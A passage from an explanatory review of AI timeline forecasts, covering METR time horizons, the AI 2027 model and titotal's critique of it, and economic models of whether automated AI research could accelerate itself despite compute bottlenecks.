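The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for such errors in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This matters little for a long-range forecast, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the pace that the AI 2027 model assumed.

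A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained, a program can score the results, and the people attempting them know as little about the background as a new employee would. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

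OpenAI's internal figures suggest that AI agents have a much shorter time horizon on real research than on METR's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded in October 2026 at 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 35 percent of those that take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. Roughly fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50 percent horizon of just over two hours in October, when the best models' horizons on METR's tasks already exceeded the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The same fit gives about 50 minutes for March, so the horizon on real work was doubling about every five months. The 80 percent horizon, however, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites slow growth at 80 percent as one reason to think that extrapolations of METR's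 measure greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI system will qualify as a *superhuman coder*. A company with such a system could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not require the system to decide which experiments are worth running.

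The first method in the AI 2027 timelines model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Estimates of that requirement varied widely. Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months of work. Eli Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he set the requirement on METR's tasks at 10 years to allow for the tasks' limitations. His 80 percent confidence interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is about 16.3.

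They took 4.5 months as the current doubling time, which lies between the seven months of METR's long trend and the 3.5 months it had found since 2024. Each simulated run then followed one of three curves. Lifland gave steady doubling a 45 percent chance and superexponential growth another 45 percent. In the superexponential runs each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The remaining 10 percent went to growth that slows, with each doubling taking 10 percent longer. Jurkovic's weights were 50, 40 and 10 percent. Before any help from AI, the central values give these waiting times from March 2025:

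| Curve | To 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | To 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each takes 10 percent less time | 29 months | 37 months |
| Each takes 10 percent more time | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland's estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder requires is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays constant, but only 8 if each doubling takes less time than the last. The required horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast if growth is superexponential.

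The model then adds about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems internally than they have released. It also accounts for AI assistance speeding up research. Lifland estimated that AI made algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code raises the factor gradually between those values, then averages it with 1 because AI assistance does not change how fast computing power grows. At Lifland's central settings, this speedup cuts the 73 months of steady doubling to about 38.

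The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human on them, then added the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. They divided the remaining distance into gaps and measured each in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, made its own estimates:

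| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
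| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second. Jurkovic's was 2027 by both. FutureSearch used only the second method, which gave 2032. Their overall medians, which also account for factors outside the models such as geopolitics and the economy, were 2030, 2028 and 2033, respectively. The story's date of 2027 was the median in three of the five model results but in none of the overall forecasts.

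### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but its overall forecast was later because of everything that METR's measure leaves out. They disagreed most about work without ready-made tests. AI companies train their systems on feedback from tests or human raters, and in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz argues that feedback on a six-month project may take about six months to produce. He also doubted that skill at making small changes to a program carries over to changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million. He expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the others had relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. Among the difficulties that the forecast might have overlooked, he thought the most likely was getting many agents to coordinate.

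*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) added three reasons for delay. Some experiments take weeks or months no matter how fast the programmers are, companies may prefer to sell products rather than automate their own research, and a slower path gives governments more time to intervene.

Both these objections and the estimates they dispute are informed guesses. But the objections show that a forecaster can accept METR's trend in full and still expect the superhuman coder five years later than Jurkovic did.

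### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the model's code and objected to its structure more than its numbers. The write-up described the superexponential curve only in words, so he worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

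H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T/α. With T = 4.5 months and α = 10 percent, that happens after 45 months, at the end of 2028. Neither the starting horizon H₀ nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs affects that date. titotal pointed out that even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still reach it by then.

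A Reddit user called mambo-12345 had tried something similar on the simulation itself, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The change adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant doubling time. But when each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the curve reaches Lifland's 10-year requirement only eight months later than before. The simulation varied most of its inputs, but it kept that 10 percent fixed in every superexponential run.

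The arguments for the curve were weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster doubling since 2024, but a one-time gain from new training methods would produce the same data. They also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less additional skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for people and even more for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer of long projects than of short ones. Finally, they had noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. If so, the older models were ready well before their release dates, and correcting for this makes progress look slower, which weakens the case for the curve.

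He also found that the steady-doubling runs weren't exponential in calendar time, because the code added the speed-up from AI assistance to every curve. When he ran that speed-up backwards, the factor for 2022 came out at about 0.6, as if AI had been holding researchers back. The cause turned out to be a mistake in the code. If x is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the code used the first of these formulas where Lifland had intended the second:

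speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, but halfway along the first gives 3.06 and the second gives 1.87. The second is the intended formula, and it shortens the 73 months of steady doubling to about 48 months, whereas the first shortens them to 38.

Other parts of the write-up did not match the code either. In the write-up, a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026. The simulation did not use that fit. It used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fit had informed his choice. At first titotal called this a falsehood, because he thought the write-up had left out the chosen dates. He later found them in a table and apologised, but he maintained that readers would assume the fit affected the result.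 A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 forecast had not come from the model. Its caption gave a shrinkage of 15 percent per doubling, whereas the model used 10 percent, and Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative.

To show how little METR's 11 data points constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves through them, each with a plausible reason for trusting some points more than others:

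| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI assistance | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration that never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's steady trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
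| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of them. The gentle acceleration is the most informative because it can be compared with his fit of the model's superexponential equation to METR's data, which left out any speedup from AI. The best fit had an initial doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling taking 8.4 percent less time than the one before, close to the values Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. Both curves matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the gentle acceleration gave a horizon of a few months and the superexponential curve gave an infinite one.

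The two fastest curves now look too early as forecasts of the superhuman coder. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to serve its models. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't show whether the horizon grew more slowly than those curves or whether the required horizons were too short.

### What the AI Futures Project conceded

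Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared, and moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. Late that year, he and his colleagues answered the critique in full in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. Fixing the speed-up formula alone delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including a few small ones of their own, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent.

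They withdrew the argument about release dates, accepted that the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of the second method fitted together badly, and agreed that they should have checked the model against the past. They replied that these problems did not make it a bad model, because large corrections are normal in a young field. They cited Davidson's model, whose date moved by about ten years once others corrected its inputs.

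On the superexponential curve, they conceded only that their original reasoning was underdeveloped, and they now thought 45 percent had been too little weight to give the curve. Their main argument, which METR's researchers had also made, relies on time horizons being measured by how long tasks take humans. Suppose an AI is better than people at coding tasks of every length, and so succeeds at least 80 percent of the time however long the task. Its 80 percent horizon is then infinite. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must go from 15 minutes to infinity over a finite amount of progress. Steady doubling can't do that, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

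titotal had rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, and the April write-up had been unsure of it. An AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, in which case the horizon would be enormous but finite. The AI Futures Project considered this possible but less likely, partly because its definition gives the AI more time and computing power on longer tasks.

An AI's time horizon can become infinite, so the objection that no real quantity can do so, which defeats the population equation of 1960, does not apply here. If an AI's success rate levels off at 79 percent on very long tasks, its 80 percent horizon is finite. A small improvement that lifts the rate to 81 percent makes the horizon infinite. But this argument establishes only that the curve ends at an infinite horizon. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges,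 and a forecast for the next few years depends on when growth becomes faster than exponential.

Their second argument was that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should need less progress. Lifland tested this against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various increases would be before working out what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling would need about 7 percent less progress than the one before between hours and weeks, and 30 percent less between weeks and years. By that standard, the model's constant 10 percent was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The project's replacement model, released in December 2025, still used a constant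 reduction, with a median of 8 percent.

They also had an answer to the nanosecond test. They thought the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. Working back from 4.5 months at 15 minutes, a doubling at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and growth from there to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This is a good answer, because nobody who believed in the curve would combine a 15-nanosecond horizon with a 4.5-month doubling time, but it doesn't remove the dependence that the test exposed. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is still T/α, and in April 2025 T came from a compromise between two trends and α was a guess.

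Their last disagreement was about whether such models are worth having. titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or a record of successful prediction, and that precise dates would make people overconfident. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that decisions depend on AI timelines whether or not anyone writes them down. Someone who enrols in law school because the future is too uncertain to consider has in effect assumed that AI will not transform the profession soon. They argued that the alternative to a rough model is intuition alone, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They compared the exercise to war games about Taiwan, which armies find useful without expecting a real war to follow the script. They also said that plans for an uncertain future should work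 if AI arrives early.

This justifies publishing a rough model, and publication allowed critics to find the errors, but it answers the complaint about presentation less well. The 27-month correction is almost as large as the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's overall medians, and readers who learned of the forecast through a dramatic story and a smooth graph had little reason to expect such a large correction. The project has since graded the story's other predictions itself.

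### Eight curves scored on later data

The dispute over the trend's shape had rested on a handful of measurements, but by April 2026 there were enough new ones for a better test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures: METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematical ability, and one based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity. It used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line on that measure means steady doubling.

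A flexible curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly, so they scored each curve on data not used to fit it. They fitted the curve to results up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later results, then moved the date forward and repeated this. The main score was the error over the six months after each cutoff.

On every measure except WeirdML, progress since 2023 had sped up rather than following a single straight line. Two separate lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other faster-than-linear curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

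A single line fitted the WeirdML data best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies had not concentrated their training on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The result is hard to reconcile with a return to doubling every seven months, and it supports the AI 2027 model's choice of a faster starting pace. It gives less support to the model's assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Two straight lines describe a single step up to a new steady rate, which is closest to titotal's third curve. The two-line fit also depends on hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have known that a second line was about to begin, and the fit does not show whether or when a third will begin.

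Six months is too short to tell apart the curves that matter most. With the AI 2027 model's central values, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.52 in six months if the doubling time stays constant and 2.56 if it shrinks. After three years, the horizon is 64 hours with a constant doubling time and about five working years with a shrinking one.

The three measures that sped up also cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train AI by trial and error. Progress may be slower where success is harder to judge. METR's November 2026 update included one such task, designing new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). FutureSearch had expected its longest delay to come from work like this, which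 has no ready-made test of success.

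## Models of AI research speeding itself up

In the AI 2027 model, Lifland and Jurkovic chose how much AI would speed up research at the start and at the end, and the code filled in the values between. Other forecasters calculate the speed-up from an equation that economists use for research in general. In that equation, better AI adds research effort, but improvements get harder to find as the easiest ones run out. If the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even if a company gets no more computers. Forecasters call this a *software intelligence explosion*.

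### The condition for acceleration

Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computation. Suppose it grows as

S′ = R × S^(1 − β)

where R is research input and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

S′/S = R / S^β

If β is 1, for example, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless the company also doubles its research input. AI companies have done this partly by hiring.

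Now let AI do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises along with S. If R = S^α, then

S′/S = S^(α − β)

Growth accelerates when α is larger than β and slows when α is smaller. The value of α is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work, and it could be higher if better software also makes each of them smarter. The equation is the same as the one behind the 1960 population curve, with α − β in place of the exponent b.

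If α − β is 0.5, every doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 3.4 times as long as the first, because 1 / (1 − 0.707) = 3.4. If α − β is −0.26, the growth rate falls, and each doubling takes 2^0.26, or 1.2, times as long as the last. The table shows the total time when the first doubling takes a year.

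| Gain in software efficiency | α − β = 0.5 | α − β = 0 | α − β = −0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5.3 years |
| 256 times | 3.2 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 65,536 times | 3.4 years | 16 years | 85 years |

After two doublings the three cases are only half a year apart. Forecasters could barely tell them apart from early data, so they have tried to estimate α and β in advance.

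### Estimates from past research

Growth accelerates when the ratio r = α/β is above 1. This ratio can be estimated from past growth in software efficiency and the number of researchers. If progress has been steady, the growing number of researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty. In the equation, this means software efficiency doubled r times for every doubling in the number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI efficiency has recently grown about 2.5 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4 times. The natural logarithms of the unrounded figures are 0.92 and 0.86, so r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

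Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared doubling times with the growth of research input in several areas of software. Ege Erdil and colleagues looked at computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in different branches of AI. Tadepalli collected their results:

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
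|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

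Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, so the historical record doesn't settle whether growth would accelerate. The number of published authors is also a poor measure of research input. Some ideas used in language models came from computer vision, for instance, and a count of language researchers leaves out the people who had those ideas.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used the ratio, r, to make a forecast. Their simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. Based on thought experiments and researchers' guesses, they assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a midpoint of 8. For r they used 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They also guessed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its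 limits, with r falling as it got closer. A Monte Carlo simulation gave about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten.

The 60 percent figure depends more on the assumed initial speed-up than on r. Davidson and Houlden attributed half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one. They drew the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and about 60 percent of the range lies above 6 on that scale. If r had been exactly 1 in every run, so that the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, the result would have been much the same.

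The ten-year figure depends more on acceleration and the guessed limits. Effective compute has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year, so ten years of progress would use up the remaining room for improvement in about half the draws. The estimate of that room came largely from asking people how far AI could surpass the learning efficiency of the brain. Davidson later accepted the criticism that the range should be much wider, and a wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

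A value of r above 1 also doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. One example comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It averages Ho and Whitfill's results to get α = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

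But an α of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as productive. Most such models assume that some of the extra effort is duplicated, and keep α at or below 1. With α at 1 and the same ratio of α to β, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The direction of the forecast depends on that ratio, but its speed depends on the difference between α and β, and the data constrain the difference less well.

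### How a fixed supply of experiments limits progress

The derivation so far treats researchers as the only input. But AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments that test their ideas. If AI increases the number of researchers while computing power stays fixed, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

Economists describe how inputs combine with a *production function*. The simplest one that fits this case is the *Cobb-Douglas* function:

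R = K^w × L^(1 − w)

where K is computing power for experiments, L is the work of human and AI researchers, and w is the weight of computing power. With w at two thirds and K fixed, a thousand times as many researchers produce only 10 times as much research. More researchers always help, but by less. The condition for acceleration becomes

α(1 − w) > β, or r > 1 / (1 − w)

so r would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. In a competitive market, w should equal computing power's share of research spending. According to The Information, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which gives w = 0.59 and a threshold of 2.4. None of the central estimates in the table reaches that. Davidson and Houlden meant their range to describe research with fixed computing power, so it shouldn't be corrected again, but estimates based only on counts of researchers do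 need the correction.

A more general form, the *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* (CES) function, allows for a firmer limit. With equal weights it is

R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for labour and capital. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows, and R approaches a ceiling that depends only on K. The table sets the present pace of research at 1 and keeps computing power fixed.

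| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

Varying σ between 0.71 and 1 hardly changes the result with ten times as many researchers, but with a million times as many, the result ranges from 5.6 to 1,000.

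Epoch AI used this function to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It cited an estimate that σ is about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and said that at that value any explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. One way to reach that conclusion is to start from the table's limit, which is that research can become at most 5.7 times as productive. If β is 1, that whole gain is used up once software is 5.7 times as efficient. From then on, even unlimited AI researchers would make slower progress than people did at the start.

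### One set of company data, two answers

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They showed that if σ is above 1, computing power doesn't change the original condition that α exceeds β. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without end only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They considered a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

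Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on prices. When pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with computers will do so. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, σ is the slope in

log(research computing per employee) = constant + σ × log(pay / price of computing)

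The slope was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose tenfold relative to the price of computing, research computing per employee rose about 380-fold. At that slope, labor and computing are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because testing an idea at close to the scale of the newest model takes far more computation now than in 2016. They calculated this number by dividing research computing by the computation used to train the company's models, which adds one variable to the equation, the logarithm of training computation. With this variable, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve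 nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because computing became cheaper relative to pay, while frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the input is computing power, they shifted spending towards it as it became cheaper, as one would expect if it could replace staff. If the input is frontier experiments, the share spent on them grew even though their price rose, as one would expect if staff could not replace them.

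Neither estimate is reliable. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computation they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio varied. The assumption also puts training computation on both sides of the second equation, where it cancels out. The estimate of σ then reflects only how staff numbers varied with prices among companies training on a similar scale.

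The first estimate has the opposite weakness. Companies trained larger models mainly because larger models worked better, but the first equation treats that growth as a response to falling prices. The estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of computing, and a different calculation in one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks reduced σ from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the checks' results as qualitatively similar, but by their own condition a value below 1 rules out endless acceleration. The 0.89 estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it is consistent with either conclusion.

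Even if 0.89 were exactly right, the limit it implies might be too distant to matter for years. With equal weights, that limit is about 325 times the present pace. Whitfill and Wu's condition concerns what happens as the number of AI researchers tends to infinity, whereas a takeoff forecast usually covers the first few orders of magnitude.

### Whether experiments have to be large

Davidson gave the most detailed reply to the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Some of his points concern the borrowed estimates of σ. These usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher,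 perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input, which fast AI researchers might manage in weeks.

Davidson also estimated σ from the maximum speed-up he found plausible. Published values of σ from the wider economy imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress by at most 2 to 100 times. He found a maximum below 10 implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the process. He therefore thought σ was probably between 0.83 and 1. This estimate depends on his judgement of what superintelligent researchers could do, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that cleverness can replace testing.

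Another problem, raised by a reader of the article, is that these ceilings depend on the mix of people and computers from which the calculation starts. The reader imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Using the same function with σ at 0.71, he would conclude that no number of brilliant colleagues could speed up the field more than about sixfold, but the present workforce is surely more than six times as productive as he would be. Equal weights for today's mix are a guess, and the real ceiling is lower than the table suggests if experiments already hold companies back, or higher if a shortage of researchers does.

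The main disagreement is over the size of the experiments. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson argued that this removes the assumption behind the bottleneck, since the supply of experiments would grow along with that of researchers. Sceptics reply that better algorithms also make the largest training run more powerful, so the number of experiments the company can run near that level stays the same. Whitfill and Wu's second equation reflects this reply.

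Davidson answered that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments had shrunk over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. It should have slowed if those experiments were essential. This is probably the best evidence for his view, but training runs kept growing during that period, and some algorithmic gains depend on that growth.

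Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain in training efficiency depends on scale. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. According to Tadepalli's summary, the innovations made AI training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Without those changes, the gain was only 2.6-fold, or about 9 percent a year. If a company with a fixed supply of computers could progress only at that rate, r would be about 0.1, and software progress would fade almost at once.

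That result is the strongest evidence for a bottleneck, although it may exaggerate one. A company whose computing power stopped growing today would still have an enormous amount and could keep looking for improvements that work at that scale. No one knows how many such improvements remain or whether small experiments can reveal them. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think that further research could plausibly improve such predictions. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that only more data can settle the question.

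Overall, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone would raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, despite any bottleneck. He added that his view might not differ much from Epoch AI's.

### The estimates of 2026

The estimates above mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, examines whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. It breaks the loop into steps and multiplies their strengths. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. If doubling algorithmic efficiency makes the next doubling come sooner, without more people or computers, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

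One analysis, which measures capability on Epoch AI's benchmark index, estimates that self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent, or about fourfold over ten points. Companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers suggest that the rise has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, or 2.4-fold over ten points. The gain per point has been increasing, however, so the analysis does not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

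This counts against the view that an explosion had already begun by mid-2026, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do all the research. The 9 percent figure comes from a period when people still did much of the work, which limited how much improvements in AI could help. It also rests on companies' own reports of uplift. In a July note, METR (2026) presented the calibration as a loose first draft, said the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

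Tadepalli's October paper also deals with partial automation, but it separates two kinds of progress that other models combine. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to outpace the growing difficulty of research, so each has its own ratio that must exceed 1.

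The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, as in the earlier table. For capability, Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, and the central estimate of the ratio is 3.45. This estimate may be too high, because AI does worse on real research than on METR's tidier tasks. In a Monte Carlo simulation, efficiency passed its test in 56 percent of draws, capability passed in 85 percent, and both passed in 49 percent. Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion.

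The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent. But the four estimates that Tadepalli combined range from 9 percent a year, based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, to a factor of 3.2 a year, based on the falling price of running AI.

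The simulation also leaves out computing power for experiments, so a shortage of it would make an explosion less likely than the 49 percent estimate. Leaving out research taste, the skill of choosing what to try and learning from the results, could make that estimate too low. If AI becomes better at this than any person, Tadepalli's model counts only a gain in efficiency, whereas the AI Futures Model treats it as the main driver of takeoff.

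## Thirty-three parameters or eight: the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to replace the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Two months later Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cut its 33 parameters to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The two models give similar dates, but the way they arrive at those dates makes the agreement less reassuring than it seems.

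### Coding, taste and self-improvement

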